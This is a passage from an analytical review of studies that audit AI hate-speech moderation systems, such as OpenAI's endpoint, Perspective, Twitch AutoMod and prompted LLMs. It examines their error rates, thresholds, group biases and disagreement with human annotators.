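The same calculation for OpenAI's average of 0.417 on "woke people" gives a minimum of only 3%, but the true share could be as high as 100%, because every sentence might score just above the cut-off. The average alone is therefore almost no help in estimating how many of those sentences OpenAI's endpoint would block.

In the prompted models, the boundary depended on the group. Mistral Large's boundary was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generally had lower boundaries, which were effectively zero for the most severe anti-Black slur. Fasching and Lelkes see this as a sign that the models may be biased in how they turn scores into decisions.

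The method does not fully support that reading. The models had to give the T or F before the number, so they did not produce a score and then apply a threshold to it. The boundary only describes how the T or F tends to vary with the number in the same answer. A model could also reasonably flag a slur even in a sentence it rates as only mildly hateful. Claude's average score for hateful sentences with that anti-Black slur was 1.0, the top of the scale, so there were hardly any low scores to show where a boundary lies. "Effectively zero" mostly means that Claude flagged nearly everything containing the word. The figures for Mistral Large have a different weakness, because it often refused to rate sentences with slurs.

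An unlucky choice of prompt does not explain why the models differ. Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts, some of which included a definition of hate speech, on 1,000 sentences and ran each prompt ten times. Each model's classifications were highly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, but different models disagreed substantially.

### Praise that contains a slur

The positive sentences produced some of the widest disagreements between systems. When the sentences praised groups by their neutral names, most systems gave scores below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. When the sentences used a racial slur instead, for example to say that all members of the group are great people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave 0.018 to 0.142, well below its cut-off.

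It isn't clear whether Claude's or OpenAI's scores were right. Fasching and Lelkes introduce these sentences as a test of slurs in "non-hateful contexts", which would make Claude's scores false alarms, but later analyse them as implicit hate, which would make OpenAI's scores misses. Written policies also differ, since Llama Guard's 2023 list would forbid the sentence and ShieldGemma's guideline might allow it. The sentence doesn't show who is speaking. It would be insulting from an outsider, whatever the compliment, but might be a reclaimed use if the speaker belonged to the group. Real posts usually give more context, but Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found that moderators agreed with community members about slurs in such posts at close to chance level.

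Praise for extremists raises a similar problem. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03 or below. The paper treats the high scores as false positives, but under a policy against praising hateful organisations, OpenAI's low scores would be the mistakes.

### What is missing without human labels

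If four of seven systems flag a sentence and three pass it, at least three must disagree with whatever label people would give it. The experiment therefore shows that the systems cannot all match any one human standard, but not which ones would fail. All seven could also agree on a sentence and still be wrong.

Sentences built from the same template can also make different claims depending on the group they name. "All Nazis are evil" has the same form as "All Muslims are evil", and the design treats both as hate speech. "Some men are violent" is true. A moderator that gave every group the same score would have to ignore such differences, so unequal scores are not in themselves a fault. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates also lack the coded language and cultural references of real posts.

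Their sentences are also all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten other languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with human perceptions and studying the effect of incitement. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest substitute is an experiment on people alone. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans a total of 20,976 artificial social media posts. The type and severity of the message affected people's judgements more than the context did, although people showed signs of favouring their own group. These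 results give some reason to expect human ratings to rise with the level of incitement, but nobody appears to have tested AI moderators on the same posts.

### Newer models

Most of the seven systems are now out of date, including all four prompted models, which are from 2024, but OpenAI's endpoint still uses the same model. Nobody seems to have tested 2026 models on the million sentences.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck, a set of constructed sentences with human labels, to test four models from Chinese companies in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966. MiniMax misclassified 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, compared with 146 for Perspective in 2020.

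They then compared the groups using only the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. For each template, they took a model's error on one group and subtracted its average error on the other six. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches it for every other group, the excess error for that template is 1 for women and −1/6 for each other group. Averaged over the 325 hateful templates, the excess miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. The 2020 BERT classifier also had an excess miss rate for women, and it was much larger.

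Comparing groups on matched templates also removed most of the apparent differences in false alarms. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for certain groups. On matched templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

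Each model also had to explain its verdicts. Hy4 passed a statement about not being able to stand "women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but flagged the same statement about trans people as hostility to the group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but it does show the model's stated standard.

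Some of these explanations are more defensible than Wang and Song acknowledge. DeepSeek passed a threat to murder "that woman" but flagged the same threat against "that trans person". "That woman" is an ordinary way to point somebody out, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait the speaker didn't need to mention. Swapping the group can therefore change what a sentence implies about the speaker's motive. But at least four of HateCheck's five annotators considered the threat against the woman hateful, and this defence doesn't apply to Hy4, which passed a sentence calling women in general sickening.

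HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the prompt did not clearly reduce the excess miss rate for hate against women. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. For hate against immigrants, Hy4's excess miss rate clearly rose, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. HateCheck counts immigrants as a group defined by national origin, but its definition does not name them, and Hy4's explanations cited that omission when it passed sentences it had previously flagged.

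## Outside audits of commercial moderation services

Customers of a commercial moderation service usually can't inspect its model or training data, and several providers say little about how they define hate. Outsiders can still test a service by sending it texts that people have labelled and comparing its results with those labels. Hartmann and colleagues did this between March and August 2024, with about five million queries to five services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. In an interview for the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann said that researchers already knew of biases in non-commercial models, and that the question was whether commercial providers had fixed them. The providers mostly hadn't, although the audit's methods probably contributed to some of the worst figures.

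### Error rates on four datasets

The four datasets were HateXplain, Social Bias Frames, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Civil Comments has longer comments written by people. A language model wrote much of the text in ToxiGen, and its hostility is mostly implicit. The team used a part of ToxiGen that human reviewers had labelled. For each dataset, they chose the categories of each service that best matched the labels and took the highest score among them. They seem to have counted any score above 0.5 as a flag. The table gives the false alarm rate, then the miss rate, in percent.

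| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
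| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

On HateXplain, where the hate is mostly explicit, every service flagged more than 40% of the acceptable posts. On Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen, where more of the hate is implicit, most services instead missed many violations. OpenAI's endpoint missed 53.4% of violations on Social Bias Frames, compared with 8.9% on HateXplain, and Perspective missed three quarters of those in ToxiGen.

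Policy differences may explain some of the misses on Social Bias Frames, because its annotators judged whether a post could offend, which is a much broader question than whether it is hateful. The false alarms on HateXplain are harder to excuse. Hartmann and colleagues describe the sample as balanced, but the accuracy and error rates of all five services fit a sample with about 59% violations. Hateful posts alone made up 31% of HateXplain in Paschalides and colleagues' test, so the audit's violations probably also include posts that were merely offensive. If so, the services' false alarms were on posts that most annotators considered normal.

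OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen contain an error. In a balanced sample, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates:

$$1 - \frac{0.056 + 0.332}{2} = 0.806$$

The reported accuracy is only 70.3%. The other four services' figures for ToxiGen fit a balanced sample almost exactly, so the sample is unlikely to be the problem. If the accuracy and false alarm rate are right, OpenAI's miss rate was about 54%, which would also give a macro F1 of 68.5%, close to the reported 68.1%. OpenAI has the lowest miss rate of the five on ToxiGen if the printed figure is used, but the corrected figure is slightly worse than Amazon's and about the same as OpenAI's own on Social Bias Frames.

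Testing a service on equal numbers of acceptable and hateful texts also makes its flags look more reliable than they would be on a website. At OpenAI's error rates on Civil Comments, 81% of its flags would be right in a balanced sample, but 4% would be right if 1% of comments were violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found low precision even among the tweets that Perspective and open-source classifiers scored highest. On average, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive without attacking a protected group.

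### The effect of keeping only unanimous labels

For the overall tests on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Without the contested texts, the services probably look more accurate than they would on everything people post. The remaining errors are also harder to attribute to disagreement among annotators. For instance, Perspective's misses on ToxiGen were texts that every annotator had called hateful.

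Perspective and Amazon both reached an AUC of about 0.97 on Civil Comments. Gordon and colleagues' classifier also had a high AUC on similar comments, but it fell to 0.73 after they corrected for disagreement. Perspective also had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, published Civil Comments.

### Badly placed thresholds

AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was higher than accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations of service and dataset. Hartmann and colleagues take this as a sign that thresholds may be causing errors. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. But most of the hateful texts scored below the threshold, and accuracy was only 61.6%.

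Some gap is normal even with the best threshold. If the scores of acceptable and hateful texts form two bell curves of equal width, the highest accuracy possible on a balanced sample is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.83 then allows an accuracy of about 75%, so Perspective fell 13 points short. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the limit is about 79%, against an actual 70.3%. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, so these are rough estimates. A clearer sign is a lopsided pair of error rates, such as Perspective's 1.2% and 75.4%. Lowering the threshold would catch many more of the hateful texts at the cost of some extra false alarms.

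A threshold of 0.5 may also have been the auditors' choice rather than the provider's. Fasching and Lelkes later estimated that OpenAI's own flags start at a score of about 0.40, though for a newer model. No single threshold would suit every dataset, since raising OpenAI's threshold would reduce false alarms on HateXplain but increase misses on Social Bias Frames. Customers would have to set thresholds using their own posts, and most of the five providers offered little or no guidance.

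### Differences between groups

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups by mixing the texts about each group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, then calculating AUC. They report that the services did best on texts about women and worse on texts about LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and Jewish people. But the ranking depends heavily on the dataset. OpenAI's AUC for texts about LGBTQIA+ people was its lowest for any group on Civil Comments (0.72) and its highest on HateXplain (0.95).

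Google's service produced the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, but half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues call this alarming and urge Google to recalibrate the service.

Google's categories may also explain its false alarms. The service scores texts for subjects as well as harms, and the audit's list of hate speech categories includes "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Politics". The paper doesn't specify which of these counted for which dataset. If "Religion & belief" counted, the service could have flagged almost any sentence about Jewish people just for being about religion. "Health" could have had the same effect on sentences about disability, where Google also did very badly. The words that contributed most to Google's false alarms included "hindu", "mormon",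 "weapon" and "tax", which fits this explanation. A customer who checked only the "Toxic" and "Insult" scores might have seen far fewer false alarms.

### Swapping identity words

The second experiment changes one word within the same sentence, which avoids differences between the datasets' texts. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 word pairs, each with a term for a marginalised group and one for a dominant group, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They applied the pairs to 25,738 short template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. For each sentence, they subtracted the score for the marginalised group's version from the score for the dominant group's. A negative result means that the marginalised group's version received the higher hate score.

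The results were most consistently negative for LGBTQIA+ people, on every service and in both sets of sentences. The size of the difference depended heavily on the word used, averaging −0.24 for gay people but only −0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+". A shift of 0.24 could move a sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past the threshold, while a shift of 0.05 would rarely change a verdict. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against words for Muslims and Jews, though this bias disappeared in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Google's score changed little when "Christian" replaced "Muslim", which puzzled the team but would be expected if a category for religion was driving the score.

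Words for Latino and Asian people often lowered the score. In one template, "Being Asian is fun" averaged 0.21 across the services, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun". The paper suggests that the models saw too few examples of hate against these groups in training. The word "white" may also raise scores, since it is common in racist posts. The test only measures the difference between two words, so it can't separate these explanations.

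Swapping identity words works less well in real posts than in templates. For example, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" turns a complaint about what the Muslim world does to Christians into one about what the Christian world does to Christians, and a lower score for that version would be reasonable. HateXplain also shows how a model could learn to rely on identity words, since 85% of its sentences containing a word for one of the marginalised groups were labelled hateful, as were 97% of those containing a word for Muslims.

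### Which words produce the errors

SHAP, the method in the third experiment, estimates how much each word contributes to a score. It hides different combinations of words, sends each version to the service and averages how much the score changes when a given word is revealed. Suppose a service scores "gay wedding" at 0.40 with both words visible, 0.50 with only "gay" visible, 0.05 with only "wedding" visible and 0.10 with both hidden. Revealing "gay" first raises the score by 0.40, and revealing it second raises it by 0.35, so its contribution is the average, 0.375. The same calculation gives "wedding" a contribution of −0.075. The two contributions add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores with both words visible and both hidden.

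The number of word combinations doubles with each extra word, so SHAP needs many queries even when it tests only a sample of them. Hartmann and colleagues therefore applied it only to the misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and this still took more than a million queries. In the false alarms, words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed heavily to the scores. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of similar words named an identity. In the misses, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often lowered the score. Other influential words, such as "penguin" and "corner", look like noise.

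Two team members then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. The table gives the main types of false alarm as percentages of each service's sample.

| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
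| Slur or swearing in a non-hateful use | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur, or a harmless word that resembles a slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Hateful, in the reader's view | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Reader unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

Flags on neutral mentions are the clearest model errors, because ordinary hate policies don't prohibit naming a group. The first row is more mixed, since it can include conspiracy theories that the readers didn't consider hate speech. The last two rows, where the dataset's label may be wrong or the text may be ambiguous, together account for 11–24% of each service's false alarms. Among the misses, the readers saw no hate in 7–12% of the texts and were unsure about another 12–18%. So the labels explain some of the disagreement, but the readers confirmed most of the sampled errors.

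These percentages are approximate. The two readers agreed only moderately well on the texts they both coded, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.6, even after excluding texts that either reader was unsure about. They also used the SHAP results to decide why a service had failed, so their coding isn't independent evidence that the service relied on identity words. The word swaps are better evidence of that.

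### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-moderate counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The table shows that all five made mistakes on counter-speech, but not how often, because the audit doesn't report how many counter-speech posts each service correctly passed. If 60 of a service's 1,000 false alarms were on counter-speech, for example, it might have flagged all 60 counter-speech posts in the dataset, or 60 out of 600.

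HateCheck tests moderation services on constructed sentences. Perspective wrongly flagged most of those that quote hate in order to condemn it, while MiniMax's 2026 model made far fewer mistakes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They cite earlier work in which it labelled counter-speech hateful and disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content. They attribute part of the problem to Perspective's input, which is a short text with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation.

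The figures for reclaimed slurs are even harder to interpret. None of Perspective's sampled false alarms were classed as reclaimed slurs, but 23% involved slurs or swearing in some other non-hateful use. The readers had to guess from a short text whether the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, and a different guess would move a post from one category to the other. The 0% therefore doesn't show that Perspective handles reclaimed slurs well.

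### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming site, gives streamers an automated moderator called AutoMod, which holds suspect chat messages for a human moderator to review. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested it in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up channels that nobody else could see and used bots to send over 107,000 comments from four labelled datasets. One bot recorded which messages appeared in the chat, and another recorded what AutoMod held and why. They set the filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender to the strictest level.

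| Dataset | Hateful messages passed | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| Social Bias Frames | 81% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

For Social Bias Frames, Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if its annotators had unanimously called it offensive, so disagreement among annotators can't explain the result. When they included less unanimous posts, AutoMod caught an even smaller share. This supports the suspicion that audits using only unanimous labels make moderators look better than they are.

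Raising AutoMod's strictness above the lowest active level improved performance by only about 1.1%. AutoMod seems to depend mainly on particular words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the neutral group names with slurs in 110 of these messages from Social Bias Frames, AutoMod blocked all of them. It also ignored the surrounding conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the team sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones.

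Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise prohibited words when somebody clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test how AutoMod handles such uses, the team chose 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write statements using them in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting called "Some Filtering" and 98.5% at the strictest setting. It held the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely" but allowed one whose writer wanted trans students in a separate class because they "gross me out".

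The 89.5% figure applies only to statements built around a few expressions that were likely to trigger the filter. The 16% in the table is a better guide for harmless messages in general, though it is inflated by DynaHate, which contains texts people wrote to fool a classifier. Blocking is less final on Twitch than on a site that deletes posts automatically, because a moderator can release a held message. In a fast-moving live chat, however, the conversation may have moved on by the time the message appears a few minutes later.

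Seven language models were given Twitch's guidelines and asked to judge a set of messages. All scored an F1 of at least 0.69, compared with 0.34 for AutoMod. AutoMod's need to work quickly might excuse some of its weakness, but the smallest of the seven models had only two billion parameters.

### Replies and replacements

Shukla and colleagues sent Twitch their findings before publication. Neither Twitch nor any of the five API providers seems to have replied publicly to the audits. OpenAI comes closest in its 2026 information for developers, where it admits that its moderation models may be biased towards some demographic attributes and says that the synthetic training sentences reduced this bias "to some degree", but does not mention the audit.

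About five weeks after Hartmann and colleagues made their last queries, OpenAI replaced the model they had tested. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the successor, based on GPT-4o, as more accurate and better calibrated. Its main evidence is a 42% improvement on an internal test covering 40 languages. That result doesn't show whether the new model is less sensitive to words such as "gay".

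Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, the month before the audit began, and will retire it on 15 March 2027. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the replacement returns several severity levels for categories including hate, while the old service made yes-or-no classifications of types such as profanity. The audit's results for Microsoft are therefore a poor guide to what a new customer would get. Amazon Comprehend's toxicity detection isn't among the three features that AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists as closed to new customers.

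Researchers will still be able to study some of Perspective's past behaviour after it shuts down at the end of 2026, because Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. But those scores come from one period, and Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

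## Studies that keep every annotator's label

Audits that use only unanimous labels leave out contested posts. Some datasets keep every annotator's label, so researchers can see which texts annotators disagree on and whether models are uncertain about the same ones.

### Where the votes split in HateXplain

The three crowd workers disagreed on the label for about half of the HateXplain posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* counts how many of the disputed posts in the test set have each majority label.

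| Majority label | Posts | Disputed | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 594 | 300 | 50.5% |
| Offensive | 548 | 372 | 67.9% |
| Normal | 782 | 278 | 35.5% |

Workers disagree most about offensive posts, partly because "offensive" falls between "normal" and "hateful". A worker who rejects that label can choose a milder or a harsher one, while the other two labels each have only one label next to them.

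In 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%), the workers chose only between hateful and offensive, which is more than the one-third expected if disputes were spread evenly across the three pairs of labels. This doesn't prove that workers disagreed most often over that pair, because the other 545 posts all had at least one vote for normal, and the paper doesn't report how many of those disputes were between normal and offensive and how many were between normal and hateful. The paper attaches a significance test to the 42.6%, but the test compares the three rates in the table.

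Merging hateful and offensive into one unsafe label hides the 405 disputes and cuts the share of disputed test posts from 49% to 28%, without changing any votes. If two workers choose hateful and one chooses offensive, the post is unsafe by three votes to none. Under a policy that prohibits only hate, the same post is a violation by two votes to one, and a single different vote would make it acceptable. At least 21% of the test posts are disputed under such a policy, because the 405 disputes remain and any disputes between hateful and normal add to them.

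In Paschalides and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Sol often labelled HateXplain's offensive posts as hate. Only 300 disputed posts have a hateful majority, so at least 105 of the 405 have an offensive majority and one vote for hateful. If GPT-6 Sol labelled posts like these as hate, its answers would count as errors even though they matched one of the three annotators' labels.

The words that the workers marked as reasons for their labels give a rough test of whether they had misread the posts. For each pair of workers on the 405 posts, the paper divides the number of words both marked by the number that either marked. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, and some pairs who disagreed had marked exactly the same words. Few of the disagreements can therefore come from one worker overlooking a slur that another noticed. The test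 can't rule out that a worker saw the slur but misapplied the instructions.

The paper then trained three BERT-based classifiers. One learned from majority labels, another learned from the proportions of votes, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 frequent annotators.

| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
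|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Vote proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Much of the 22-point drop on disputed posts is unavoidable, because the majority label from three workers often differs from what most people would choose. But the workers' split doesn't explain some of the errors. On disputed posts, the first classifier matched the majority 57.9% of the time and the dissenter 29.1% of the time, which implies that it gave about 13% of these posts a label that none of the workers had chosen.

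Keeping the separate votes made the classifiers less confident in their errors but no more accurate on disputed posts. The lower confidence would help a platform that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The paper did not test guard models, so it isn't clear whether they would benefit in the same way.

### The 98.3% agreement in Singapore

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), a study of Singaporean forum comments, shows how high agreement can look once disputed texts are removed. Foo and Khoo used labels from GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 to train a moderation classifier for Singlish, an English creole. They checked these labels against the answers of 95 crowd workers, with three workers labelling each of 11,997 comments. All three workers agreed on whether a comment concerned self-harm in 95.5% of cases and on whether it was violent in 94.3%. They agreed less often on whether it was hateful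 (70.6%), toxic (67.3%) or unsafe overall (52.9%).

When all three workers agreed with each other and all three models did too, the workers and models gave the same answer on "hateful" 98.3% of the time. This figure covers only 5,450 comments, or 45% of the sample. Based on the reported rates of agreement among the workers and among the models, about 8,000 should probably have qualified, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

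The 98.3% is also poor evidence that the models can recognise hate, because hardly any of the comments were hateful. The models labelled 0.4% of the full dataset hateful, and at that rate they would have flagged about 22 of the 5,450 comments. They disagreed with the workers on about 93. If the workers rejected all 22 flags, the other 71 disagreements would be comments that every worker called hateful and no model flagged. If the workers accepted all 22, there would be 93 such comments, and the models would have caught 22 out of 115. So the models probably caught no more than about a fifth of the comments that the workers unanimously called hateful. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the workers on between 97.9% and 98.7% of the comments.

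### Conversations with 112 raters

Three votes are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one. The DICES-350 dataset has 112 raters for every item, but the items are conversations with Google's chatbot LaMDA rather than social media posts. Crowd workers tried to steer the chatbot onto sensitive topics, and the raters judged its last reply.

They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), a single "yes" to any of them made a rater's overall verdict unsafe. This rule magnifies small slips. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each question, would call 28% of perfectly safe conversations unsafe:

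$$1 - 0.98^{16} = 0.28$$

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models' ratings of the same conversations with the share of human raters who had said "unsafe". When GPT-4 analysed the conversation before giving a yes-or-no verdict, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with that share. The median human rater had a correlation of 0.51. GPT-4 did better than about four in five raters, but worse than the average of three random raters, which had a correlation of 0.72.

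A standard formula for averaging raters puts these figures on one scale. If each rater has a correlation of $r_1$ with the consensus and their errors are independent, the average of $k$ raters has a correlation of

$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r_1^2}}$$

With $r_1 = 0.51$ and $k = 3$, the formula gives 0.72, the same value the study measured. GPT-4's 0.59 corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.5, so its verdict was about as useful as the labels of one and a half crowd workers. A developer can improve on one worker's label by adding more workers, but asking GPT-4 again would help much less because it would tend to repeat its errors.

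Some of those errors formed a clear pattern, with GPT-4 stricter than the raters about hate and stereotypes and more lenient about advice. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most raters considered unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on subjects such as medicine or relationships. It flagged 21 that most raters considered safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had either made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or answered a hateful user neutrally instead of objecting. Movva and colleagues rule out noise in the human ratings as the cause, because the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.95, but they acknowledge that a different prompt might have changed the result.

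Expert labels are another possible standard. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared over 100 crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts on 350 chatbot conversations. Their disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations and in the reasons people gave. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on labels from its own specialists, so some of the model's disagreements with crowd labels may reflect differences between specialists and the crowd.

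#### Whose ratings does GPT-4 match?

Earlier work on DICES had found that demographic groups rated the conversations differently. White men, for instance, were more likely to call them safe. Movva and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others, dividing raters into ten groups by race and gender. They shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times to see what correlations chance alone would produce, and all ten real correlations fell within the range of the shuffled ones.

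This is not evidence that GPT-4 treats the groups equally. With 112 raters, there were only about eleven per group. For Latina women, the shuffled correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test would probably have missed a difference of several hundredths. Within each group, the standard deviation of raters' correlations with GPT-4 ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, compared with 0.107 for all raters together, so race and gender generally did little to predict how well a rater agreed with GPT-4.

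Testing on more datasets has not clearly shown which demographic groups models agree with most. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) tested two models on five datasets about offensive text. Both agreed most with white annotators on four datasets, but with Hispanic annotators on Social Bias Frames. On another dataset, whether the models agreed more with men or with women depended on the sample drawn. According to the 2025 version of the paper, agreement depended less on demographics than on how sensitive an annotator was, how much the annotator's group agreed internally and how difficult the text was.

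### Did the models get hate speech backwards?

Because the Measuring Hate Speech corpus keeps each annotator's ten answers, researchers can compare models with people question by question. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) made this comparison in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, using small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. All the models' ratings closely tracked the annotators' on whether a comment insults, humiliates or attacks somebody. On respect, sentiment and hate speech, the models' ratings were "systematically inverted", falling when the annotators' ratings rose.

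A mismatch in the direction of the scales is a much simpler explanation for this than a real difference in judgement, which would require the models to find a comment more respectful the more people thought it disrespectful, while still recognising it as an insult. In the survey, the answers on respect and sentiment run from hostile to friendly, and those on insult and humiliation run from "disagree" to "agree", so a higher number means a friendlier comment on the first two questions and a more hostile one on the others. To calculate the corpus's hate score, researchers reverse the first two scales so that a higher number always means a more hostile comment. If somebody reverses the human answers but not the model's, "strongly disrespectful" becomes 4 for the humans but stays at 0 for the model, and a correlation that should be 0.8 comes out as −0.8.

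Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They gave the same ten questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3, and coded every answer so that a higher number meant more hate. No inversion appeared, and the overall scores derived from the models' answers ranked nearly 6,000 comments in almost the same order as the human scores (rank correlation 0.916).

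The inverted answers on hate speech itself are harder to explain, because that question has only the options yes, no and unclear. Numbering "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2 would be enough to invert them. In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) asked a small Llama 3.1 model the hate speech question on the same corpus and found clearly positive agreement with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.50 to 0.73). Qwen 3's kappa in the same study was between −0.11 and −0.23, which is worse than chance and may be another coding problem.

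The other main result from Jradi and colleagues comes from a regression that combined the models' ten ratings to predict the corpus's hate score. It explained up to 71% of the variation in that score. This result doesn't depend on the direction of the scales, because a regression can give a reversed rating a negative weight. The models' answers about respect and sentiment could therefore still have been useful, even though their signs were reversed.

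#### Where the models really do differ from people

Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater flags things. For comment $n$, question $i$, rater $j$ and answer $k$, it sets

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing an answer over the next milder one. It rises with the comment's hatefulness $\theta_n$ and falls with the question's difficulty $\delta_i$, the rater's threshold $\alpha_j$ and the step $\tau_k$ between the two answers.

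All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human, so they attributed hateful features to comments more readily. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds (correlation of 0.52). These estimates rest on only 70 comments, but each comment had more than 200 human annotations.

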